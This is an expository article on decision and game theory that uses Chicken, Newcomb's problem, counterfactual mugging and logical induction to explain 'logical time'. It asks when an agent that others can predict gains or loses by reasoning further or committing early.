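# Logical time and how much an agent should compute before committing itself

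## What do commitment, prediction and limited reasoning mean here?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose. Game theory covers cases where each agent's result also depends on what the others choose. The standard models in both fields describe agents who immediately see every consequence of what they know, without effort. Real agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, reason in steps and have to stop at some point. Logical time is an informal ordering of agents and facts, based on which computations depend on which others. It gives a way to ask when an agent should stop reasoning if others can predict that reasoning.

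Suppose a negotiator for a small supplier meets a buyer tomorrow to divide the profit from a joint product. Each can hold out for the larger share or be ready to settle, and if both hold out, the deal fails. The buyer has dealt with her for years and can predict fairly well how she will reason. She has a free hour tonight, which she could use to work out what he is likely to do. Normally that would help, because she would want to settle if he is going to hold out, and hold out if he is ready to settle. But if the buyer expects her to predict that he will hold out and to settle as a result, he has a strong reason to hold out. If she had instead decided to hold out without working out what he would do, and he had foreseen that, he might have settled. But he might also have decided to hold out in the same way, and then the deal would fail.

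### The game of Chicken

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. The negotiation above has the structure of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Swerving corresponds to being ready to settle, and going straight corresponds to holding out. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

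| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against what the other player does. Here the best response to swerving is to go straight, which gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and the best response to going straight is to swerve, which gives 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, as in the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015). Chicken has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in both exactly one driver swerves. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by going straight while the other swerves.

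There is a third equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, swerving yields 3 − 2*p* on average and going straight yields 4 − 4*p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/2, so in equilibrium each driver goes straight half the time. Each then averages 2, and they crash in one round out of four.

So the payoffs don't determine which driver gets the 4. Each should go straight if the other is more likely than not to swerve, and each knows that the other is making the same estimate. The chapter on Chicken in *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that refusing to play amounts to swerving, so a driver can't avoid the problem by declining. It also notes that reputation matters in repeated play, because opponents are readier to swerve against a driver who has won by going straight. A player's gain depends heavily on what the other player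 expects, and a player can try to change that expectation.

### Commitment and policy

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices. It removes options and adds none, but it can still benefit the person who makes it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows the true figure, the buyer can't talk the price down. Suppose, however, that the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, and any other price above $16,000 would also leave him with a loss. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

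The bet works only if the buyer cannot undo it and the seller can see it. Schelling noted that the seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, so the bet binds only to the extent that such a deal is hard to arrange. He called a commitment that the other side does not know about "a needless surrender of flexibility". He also denied that intelligence is always an asset in bargaining, because a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as someone who actually is. In Chicken, the equivalent of the bet is throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching.

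A policy fixes an action for every situation or piece of information the agent might encounter. For example, a driver who will see the other driver's move before making her own has four policies: always swerve, always go straight, copy him, or do the opposite. Doing the opposite is best-responding, and it would be the best of the four if his move did not depend on hers. But he might forecast her policy and choose his move with that in mind.

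- If she does the opposite, he gets 1 by swerving and 4 by going straight, so he goes straight and she gets 1.
- If she always swerves, he again goes straight and she gets 1.
- If she copies him, he gets 3 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 3.
- If she always goes straight, he gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 4.

A commitment is whatever stops an agent from dropping her policy when the moment comes to act on it. Without one, the policy may be only an intention. Always going straight gets her the 4 only if she really would go straight at a driver who is not going to swerve, even though doing so would leave her 1 worse off than swerving.

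Prediction changes what makes a commitment credible. Schelling's buyer needs a certified bet because the seller cannot read his mind. A predictor is an agent or process that acts on a forecast of another agent's choice. Against a good predictor, an agent needs no certificate if it is the sort of agent that will in fact follow through. But it also cannot bluff successfully or hide that it would give way under pressure.

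### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle about making a choice that has already been predicted comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and that it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both.

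| | Agent takes the opaque box alone | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor forecast the opaque box alone** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Predictor forecast both** | $0 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both yields $1,000 more either way. The argument for taking one box is based on the predictor's accuracy. If the forecast is right 99% of the time for either choice, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. The averages would be equal if the forecast were right 50.05% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes, so they take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists also count what the act indicates about the state of the world, so they take one.

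Opinion on Newcomb's problem has stayed divided. The lecture slides *newcomb paradox again* reproduce figures from David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2023 report on what philosophers believe, in which 39.0% chose two boxes, 31.2% chose one, and the rest gave some other answer. The slides also include a 2016 readers' poll in which 53.5% of 31,854 votes were for one box.

Newcomb's problem can arise even without a predictor who has uncanny powers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each do better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both act selfishly. Several philosophers have observed that when the two players think alike and know it, each faces a Newcomb problem, because one player's choice is good evidence of the other's but has no effect on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts.

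Both sides of the dispute over the boxes can agree that an agent who hears about the arrangement before the predictor makes its forecast should, if it can, make itself into an agent that will take one box, because this affects what the predictor puts in. For the question of when to settle on a policy, this agreement matters more than the dispute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the point uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, and causal decision theorists can accept it while still holding that taking two boxes is right once the forecast is in. Schwarz's own view is that an agent bound in this way is carrying out a plan when the boxes appear and no longer decides anything.

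It is much less clear that an agent should bind itself like this before it knows which predictors it will meet. Schwarz describes a second demon, who puts the million in the box only if the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Anyone sensible takes both boxes from this demon. Agents disposed to take one box in the original problem then leave with $1,000, while those disposed to take both leave with $1,001,000. Some readers will find the second demon contrived, and one commenter on Schwarz's post objected that people reward trustworthiness all the time and hardly ever punish it. Still, the example shows that the value of a policy depends on who is predicting, and an agent that fixes its policy early has to guess who that will be.

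### Updatelessness and the counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent who takes one box expects to find money in it, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which following the better policy brings a guaranteed loss. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and the game will never be repeated.

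Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and refusing has an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying means giving up $100 for no return, and the agent never had a chance to sign a binding contract.

An updateless agent pays the $100 on tails because it follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, here the one before the toss, even after learning more. Despite the name, such an agent does take in information and can act on it. Its policy may be to stop at red lights and drive on at green ones, for example. But it doesn't reconsider its choice of policy when it learns something new. An agent that does reconsider keeps its $100 on tails, and for that reason gets nothing on heads. People disagree about whether paying is rational, much as they do about the two boxes.

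Later in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, pays $10,000 to an agent who would have paid in the even case. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100. But an agent that has not computed the digit has no reason to favour odd over even, so the policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950.

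In the coin case, an event in the world moves the agent from its earlier beliefs to its later ones, but in the digit case the agent can get there by arithmetic alone. Once it has computed the digit, handing over $100 looks as pointless as it did after the toss. To pay anyway, the agent needs logical updatelessness, which means being updateless about the results of its computations as well as about its observations.

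The digit version has a difficulty that the coin version lacks, because a coin could have landed the other way but an even digit of pi could not have been odd. Wei Dai, who had recently proposed an updateless decision theory, objected in the comments that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a digit were different. The result depends on how Omega's program handles the impossible supposition. Dai added that the problem disappears if Omega instead asks what the agent would do if told that the digit is odd, or even, since Omega can find that out by running the agent's program on that input.

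### Uncertainty about what one could work out

The agent in the second version has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Somebody might know the exact physical state of both calculators and still not know what they will display. If that person then hears that the one on Mars shows 56,088, they will conclude that the one on Venus shows the same. No signal has passed between the calculators, but both displays depend on the same product, which the person had not computed.

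The supplier's negotiator is partly in this position. Years of letters and past deals may already give her all the information she needs to predict what the buyer will do, and she may lack only the hour it would take to work it out.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent such a state. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then the statement that it is a 7 follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated the digit.

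Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it runs longer. It works like a stock market in which each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A logical inductor is defined by the condition that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit these prices. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines exploitation as trading so that the possible value of one's holdings grows without limit while the possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues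 derived many useful properties from this condition. For example, if the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large *n*. The algorithm often detects patterns among sentences long before anyone could check them one by one, and its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm wastes computing power. It also doesn't make decisions, including decisions about which question to think about next.

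## What is logical time?

Logical time is an informal ordering in which A is earlier than B if B's computation depends on the result of A's. Suppose the negotiator works out tonight that the buyer will hold out tomorrow, and decides to settle for that reason. Her decision comes first by the clock, but the buyer's is logically earlier because hers depends on it.

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of the logical inductor, pictures the ordering as a network. Its nodes are facts, events and the agent itself, and arrows lead from each node to the nodes it affects. A node is in the agent's past if a path of arrows leads from it to the agent, and in the agent's future if a path leads from the agent to it. Garrabrant calls the remaining nodes "space-like separated" from the agent, a physics term for events too far apart for a signal to pass between them.

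Even something that happened long ago is space-like separated from an agent if it affects neither what the agent observes nor the algorithm the agent runs. Someone calculating how the whole network turns out could evaluate such a node before or after the agent and get the same result. For the negotiator, the buyer's old letters are in the past and his answer to her offer is in the future, while a coin that a stranger tossed this morning in another country is space-like separated from her.

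In this view, an agent observes its past and controls its future, though it may not want that control. Garrabrant's example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." An agent makes this sentence true by giving it a probability of 0.3 and false by giving it 0.7.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box before the agent chooses. But if it predicts the choice by working through the agent's reasoning, the contents of the box depend on the outcome of that reasoning, so they are in the agent's logical future. A causal decision theorist can accept this description and still take both boxes.

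### Chess and Parfit's Hitchhiker

The term "logical time" came up in a conference call between several people working on decision theory. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) sets out the idea in writing, with an example from chess. A player thinks about moving her bishop, imagines how the game would continue, and finds that she would lose a few moves later, so she leaves the bishop where it is. The losing game never takes place on the board, but it is logically earlier than the real game because the real game depends on how the imagined one went.

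A second example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her once they arrive. In abramdemski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for research on facial expressions, who judges from the traveller's face whether he will pay. Ekman has learned from experience how people's expressions relate to their behaviour, so he doesn't need to reconstruct the traveller's reasoning. According to abramdemski, the connection between expression and behaviour rests on a logical fact much earlier than the case at hand. The product that the calculators on Mars and Venus both display is an earlier fact of the same kind.

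The commenter dranorter, who helped to coin the term, recalled that the hitchhiker was its original motivation. Suppose Ekman has already caught the hitchhiker lying about the payment. Repeating the promise won't help, because he is still the person who lied a moment ago. He has to show that he has since learned from the case in which he lied and died in the desert. He also has to show that he won't change his mind during the drive, when he will have plenty of time to think and so move to a later point in logical time. In clock time, he decides whether to pay when he reaches the town, but he needs Ekman to see that he has already been through that decision.

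An agent that tries to predict something is trying to be logically later than it. Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later, though in games like Chicken it can be better to be earlier. A comment under *Predictable Exploration*, a post about how agents can learn the effects of being predictable, points out that an agent that thinks less before deciding places itself earlier, or "upstream of more things".

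### Ordering theorems by the length of their proofs

In a toy model of logical time, a program proves every theorem of some formal system, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. A theorem's logical time is the point at which the program proves it. Some of these theorems state what a given program will output, so agents and predictors have a place in this order too.

However, the order depends on the axioms. A stronger logic, one with additional axioms, can prove more theorems and can prove some of the old ones in far fewer steps. A reasoner can therefore be later than another in either of two dimensions, the length of the proofs it searches through or the strength of the logic it uses.

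The comments under *Predictable Exploration* include a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is ahead in thinking time and Omega is ahead in the strength of its axioms. The agent has a very long time to reason in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Omega has much less time but one more axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent (that it never proves a contradiction). Omega puts the million in the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box.

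Omega's search is short, so the agent can run the same search and still have most of its time left. It then knows what is in the box, and taking both boxes yields more whatever the box contains. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes, so a sound search finds no proof that it will take only one, and the box is empty.

According to abramdemski, the agent gets the order wrong. Judging by proof length in its own logic, the agent places Omega's forecast before its own choice and concludes that it can't influence the forecast. It can't recognise that Omega's extra axiom may give a short proof about the agent's long computation. An outside observer can see that agents who act as if they controlled the forecast would do better.

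*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives an idealised version of the same contrast, based on an idea by Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the logical induction paper. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. One side has the stronger axioms (those of standard set theory), and the other has the stronger oracle.

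| | Agent's choice | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has the stronger axioms, Omega the stronger oracle** | One box | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent has the stronger oracle, Omega the stronger axioms** | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent can prove that Omega's forecast will be correct with the stronger axioms, but not with the weaker ones. If it has the proof, it knows that it will never take both boxes and find the million, so it takes only the opaque box.

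According to a comment under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one could defend the choice of the agent with the weaker axioms to take both boxes, because it doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the commenter also finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0 and doesn't prove that it would yield $1,000,000. If the agent merely didn't know how reliable the predictor was, we would expect it to prove neither.

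### How a short computation can forecast a long one

Logical induction is supposed to merge the two dimensions into one. A logical inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic can learn from experience to trust a stronger theory. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the stronger theory is consistent, the inductor eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. This is enough for forecasting programs that stop. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove that such a program gives the wrong output, because running the program amounts to proving the right output. So running the inductor longer can largely substitute for a stronger logic, and abramdemski treats the two as more or less the same.

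This also matters for the agent facing Omega. To get the million by its own reasoning, it would have to stop early enough that Omega could still prove what it does, but late enough to have seen that Omega's forecasts are sound. A comment under *Predictable Exploration* argues that an agent that searches for proofs is very unlikely to have such a stopping point. A logical inductor probably has one, because it can come to trust Omega before it can check Omega's axioms.

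Even with the dimensions merged, a longer computation doesn't always predict better. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and its first run takes a day, its second ten days, its third a hundred, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor will eventually learn the pattern, and from then on it is nearly certain by day *n* that the *n*th output will fit, long before that run could finish. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the rest.

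An agent that thinks for a long time is also a slow program. If it settles into a reliable pattern of decisions in some kind of situation, a logical inductor that has run for a relatively short time can forecast what it will do, even if the agent uses far more computing power. But the theorem puts no limit on how long the inductor takes to learn the pattern, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular predictor has run for long enough.

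The forecast can also be wrong unless it comes from running the agent's computation. Even if it is right 99 times in 100, the agent's actual choice still adds some information. Forecasting with a stronger logic carries a similar risk, because adding an axiom can make a consistent system inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves false forecasts as readily as true ones.

### Can the order contain loops?

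In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses as if she had already seen the other's choice, so in logical time each choice would have to come after the other. According to abramdemski, either prediction can create loops in logical time, much as time travel would in ordinary time, or such loops are impossible and the traditional models of game theory are flawed.

Philosophers have run into a similar problem. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, introduced a kind of equilibrium that allows both players to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He conceded that such equilibria seem to assume "an unintelligible causal loop" in which the players' actions influence each other.

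Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes agents that can reason about each other without getting stuck in an endless loop. They do this by looking for proofs, and selfish agents that know each other's source code can end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each cooperates because it has proved that the other will, it is hard to say that either choice comes first.

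Logical inductors can also predict each other well, and their logical order is easier to work out. Each learns from what similar agents have done in similar situations, including smaller problems and versions of the same problem in which the players had less time to think. Those cases are logically earlier than both agents. Each agent bases its forecast on this shared past, so neither has to wait for the other's final choice. Because the forecasts are slightly fallible, each final choice still adds information to the forecast of it and comes logically later, which in abramdemski's view breaks the loop.

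Garrabrant has looked for a solution by representing the agent's choice at two levels of detail. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the choice would come before the predictor fills the boxes, and the full physical choice would come afterwards. With a separate node for each, no arrow has to run backwards in time. But the details of a choice determine its abstract description, so a standard causal diagram would have an arrow from the detailed node back to the earlier, abstract one. Garrabrant regards this as an unsolved problem in the theory of causation.

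### Objections

Logical time has no agreed definition, and abramdemski discourages attempts to define it except as part of formal work on logical causality. The post offers it as an aid to intuition that readers shouldn't take too seriously. The lack of a definition does little harm in the chess example, because anyone can trace which calculation used which result. The hitchhiker example is harder, because saying that Ekman's forecast depends on the traveller's reasoning requires saying what Ekman would have forecast if that reasoning had come out differently. This is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case if some logical fact were different. According to abramdemski, logical time adds nothing formally to a theory of logical counterfactuals, so it is only as well founded as that theory.

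The theory is unfinished. An early conjecture was that B would follow from A, in the counterfactual sense, when there is a short proof that A implies B. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. Option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and option 2 pays 5. The agent picks option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that option 1 would pay 10. Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so option 1 would pay 10. Yet there is a proof that it would pay 0:

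1. Suppose the agent picks option 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that option 1 pays 10.
2. It also proves that the agent picks option 1, since this can be checked by running the agent's search.
3. So it proves that the agent receives 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. In that case option 1 pays 0.

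Each step is valid, but only because the agent never picks option 1, and the result is not what anyone means by "what would have happened". *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by comparing the shortest proof of a consequence with the shortest proof of its opposite. This gives the right answer here if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a note at the top of the post reports a counterexample to the new version too. A later proposal, *Counterfactual Induction*, modifies logical induction to give well-defined answers about impossible cases, but it has to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general measure.

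Two agents also may not share one ordering. As dranorter pointed out, the traveller could easily prove his place in logical time if he and Ekman had the same concept of it, much as people prove that they remember an event by mentioning a small detail. But agents may be unable to agree on which imaginary earlier rounds count, or may have no incentive to. The agent and Omega already disagree when each measures time by proofs in its own logic. Logical induction would remove this disagreement if both had run for long enough, but it is still an open question, raised by dranorter, when agents would have reason to use compatible orderings.

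The sharpest criticism was of a claim about probability that Garrabrant drew from the network, though one can reject the claim without rejecting the network. Garrabrant argued that an agent needs no probabilities for its past, because it knows what is there, and that the usual arguments for Bayesian probability don't apply to its future, because they assume that facts don't depend on what the agent believes about them. That leaves probabilities only for the space-like separated nodes. A commenter who had published a theorem on the foundations of probability called this completely wrong. None of the theorems behind Bayesian probability mentions time, the commenter wrote, and if people knew their past there would be no need for detectives. When someone tosses a coin and covers it, the coin has already landed, but those watching don't know which side is up. And most of the future, such as the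 date when the Sun will engulf the Earth, doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

Several of these examples don't work as objections to Garrabrant, because he doesn't define past and future by clock time. The hidden face of the coin has not affected the observer, so it counts as space-like separated from her, as does the fate of the Sun. But Garrabrant conceded that the known and unknown parts of the past can't always be separated. If someone picks a coin's bias at random and tosses the coin many times, an observer who sees some of the tosses still doesn't know the bias, although it is logically earlier than what she saw, so she needs a probability for something in her past.

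The evidence is mixed for facts that depend on the agent's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues considered sentences, each of which states that its own price on a certain day will be below 80 cents. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which prices will be below it. So a logical inductor can give sensible probabilities to facts it controls, as the critic would expect. But the price determines whether the sentence is true, and the usual arguments for Bayesian probability were not made for such a case.

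## When does knowing the other player's move do harm?

An agent that is logically later than another can learn the other's move before choosing its own. If an agent faces only nature, learning more before it chooses can't hurt it on average. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

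### Good's theorem

Good considered an agent that has to pick one of several acts A₁, A₂ and so on. It can pick now, or it can first learn the answer to some question, free of charge, and then pick. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability of the *k*th possible answer, and EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the average payoff the agent expects from the *j*th act if that answer is true. The two options are then worth:

- Choosing now: maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)
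- Learning first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

An agent that learns the answer before choosing can use the best act for each answer, while an agent that chooses now has to use the same act for all of them. Learning first still leaves the agent free to choose the act it would have chosen now, so the expected maximum is at least as large as the maximum expectation. It is larger if some possible answer would make the agent switch to a better act.

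Suppose the payoffs are those of Chicken, but a faulty computer controls the other car and makes it go straight half the time and swerve half the time. A driver who can't see which it will do averages 2 whether she swerves or goes straight. If she can see its move first, she gets 4 by going straight when it swerves and 1 by swerving when it goes straight. That averages 2.5, so looking is worth 0.5 to her.

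The proof assumes that nothing else reacts to the agent's learning. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes an agent who chooses between a black box and a white box and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if it predicted that the agent wouldn't. The other box is empty. Agents who look usually take the black box and get $1, while agents who don't look usually take the white box and get $2. The weather is irrelevant. Looking costs money because the predictor foresaw it and filled the boxes accordingly.

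In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent facing Newcomb's problem is allowed to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Someone who would look and then take both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty, so an evidential decision theorist declines to look.

Schwarz rebuilt the proof and found that it needs at least two conditions. First, the probability of each answer must not depend on whether the agent looks. This fails for the boxes. Second, an act must be worth as much to an agent who knows the answer as to one who doesn't. This fails for a reader who learns who the villain is before starting a crime novel. The novel differs from the boxes because the knowledge spoils the book directly, without anyone else reacting to it. One commenter suggested treating reading with suspense and reading without it as different acts.

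### Leaders and followers

Now suppose the other car has a driver. He moves first and she sees his move, or she is logically later and can work it out. In game theory, he is the leader and she is the follower. She will do the opposite of what he does, and he knows this, so he goes straight. The leader therefore gets 4 and the follower gets 1, whereas each averages 2 in the randomised equilibrium.

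Seeing the move raises her payoff by 0.5 against the faulty computer and lowers it by 1 against the driver. She responds equally well in both cases, but the driver goes straight every time because she can see the move, whereas the computer goes straight half the time regardless.

In rock-paper-scissors, the follower has the advantage because she knows the leader's throw before choosing her own. If the loser pays the winner 1, she wins 1 every time, whereas two players who throw at random without knowing each other's throw average 0. Von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to throwing each of the three with probability 1/3 still averages 0, because the follower knows the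 probabilities but not the throw. The leader can safely reveal this policy as long as the follower can't predict which throw it will produce.

In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and extra information never lowers the equilibrium payoff of the player who gets it. She can ignore the information and play the strategy that was best without it, which guarantees her the old payoff whatever her opponent does. In Chicken, ignoring the information doesn't guarantee her the old payoff. The most she can guarantee herself is the 1 she gets by swerving, which is also her payoff against the leader.

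So in a game, knowing the other player's move does harm if that player foresees that the one who knows will know it, and gains from the reaction. This condition fails for the faulty computer, which foresees nothing, and in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent gains nothing from a well-informed reply. The predictors in philosophers' puzzles fit the rule less well, because they pay out as the puzzle stipulates whether or not they gain anything. In one of Schwarz's cases, nobody even foresees the learning. A psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to choose when it has no evidence about them. Someone else then offers the agent a note that correctly names the box 90% of the time. According to causal decision theory, the agent can expect $1 without the note but only 90 cents with it, because it will follow the note once it has read it.

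### Does the harm come from knowing, or from being known to know?

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) uses a simplified market of two firms to show when knowing the other player's move does harm. The first firm can produce a normal amount or expand, and the second can produce a normal amount or cut back. Each cell lists the first firm's payoff first.

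| | Second firm produces normally | Second firm cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm produces normally** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **First firm expands** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the second firm can't see the first's move, producing normally is the first firm's better choice whatever the second does. The second then also produces normally, and each gets 6. If the second firm can see the first's move, and the first knows this, the first expands. The second firm's best reply is to cut back, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and the first gets 7. The second firm's payoff therefore falls from 6 to 2 because it can observe the first's move, even though the observation is free and perfectly accurate.

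However, this comparison changes two things, because in the second game the first firm also knows that its rival can see its move. The game theorist Abraham Neyman made this point in 1991, and Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer used it to separate the two effects. In their combined game, chance decides whether the second firm sees the first firm's move. The second firm knows whether it can see the move, but the first knows only the probability.

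- If the probability is at most 2/3, the first firm produces normally, and the second gets 6 whether it can see or not.
- If the probability is at least 3/4, the first firm expands, and the second gets 2 whether it can see or not.
- In between, the first firm randomises and expands two times in three. The second firm then averages about 3.3 if it can see and 2.7 if it can't.

Whatever probability the first firm gives to the second firm seeing its move, the second firm does at least as well if it can see the move as if it can't. The harm comes from the first firm's belief that the second can probably see. Likewise, the supplier's negotiator loses nothing by spending her free hour predicting the buyer if he doesn't suspect that she might. But if he is nearly sure that she uses such hours to predict him, he will hold out, and she will do badly even on a night when she doesn't try to predict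 him.

The second firm could also keep its information and avoid the harm if it could bind itself to produce normally whatever it saw, and the first firm knew this. Expanding would then bring the first firm 4 instead of 6, so it would produce normally, and the second firm would get its 6 back.

The harm doesn't always fall on the player who gets the information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite examples from Bassan and colleagues (1997) in which information about the payoffs helps both players, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who doesn't, or hurts both.

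### Should an agent ever regret having more computing power?

In August 2009, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as though it controlled the result of the computation it runs, wherever that computation runs. Two copies of such an agent cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each treats its choice as determining the other's.

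Dai described a game that seemed to punish this. Omega has built two programs that follow timeless decision theory and can't modify themselves, and it invites someone to submit a third. The first two read the third's source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it has. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 6.

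Suppose the third program follows causal decision theory and so never cooperates. Each of Omega's programs has an even chance of facing its twin, so cooperating is worth 2.5 on average. If it refused, its twin would refuse too, and it would get only 1. Omega's programs therefore cooperate, and the causal program gets 6 whenever it plays. A third program that followed timeless decision theory would get 5. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners".

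Yudkowsky replied that this comes close to playing against a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard does go logically first, because it responds to nothing, but for the same reason it can't adapt to anything more complicated. Winning sometimes doesn't make it smarter than its opponents. And if someone picks the cardboard after working out how Omega's programs will respond to it, that choice depends on what those programs do, so it is questionable whether the cardboard still comes first. Yudkowsky also suggested that Omega's programs might refuse to cooperate with anyone if the third program was a causal one, to discourage people from submitting it.

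Dai then proposed that the logical order depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B goes first, because B can treat A's choice as a response to its own, while A has to take B's choice as given. The agent with more computing power would therefore move second. Yudkowsky answered that "moving second is a disadvantage", at least in every example so far, including Chicken, and asked for counterexamples.

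Yudkowsky did not accept that more computing power could therefore be a handicap, because an agent can always use less of it, and an agent with more knowledge can always act as it would have without that knowledge. He called a rational agent's regret at having either a "sure sign of reflective inconsistency", meaning that the agent's own theory would recommend replacing that theory. He also thought that if both players want to go first, probably neither will, so the solution can't be a fixed order of moves.

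Dai had two objections to the idea that an agent can always choose to use less computing power. First, its decision to compute less may be correlated with its opponent's decision to do the same. In Chicken, for example, two drivers who reason alike might both decline to predict each other and go straight, and then each gets 0. Second, the opponent may not believe that the agent has held back, because the opponent isn't powerful enough to check by simulating the agent. An agent that lacks the computing power, and whose opponent knows this, has neither problem.

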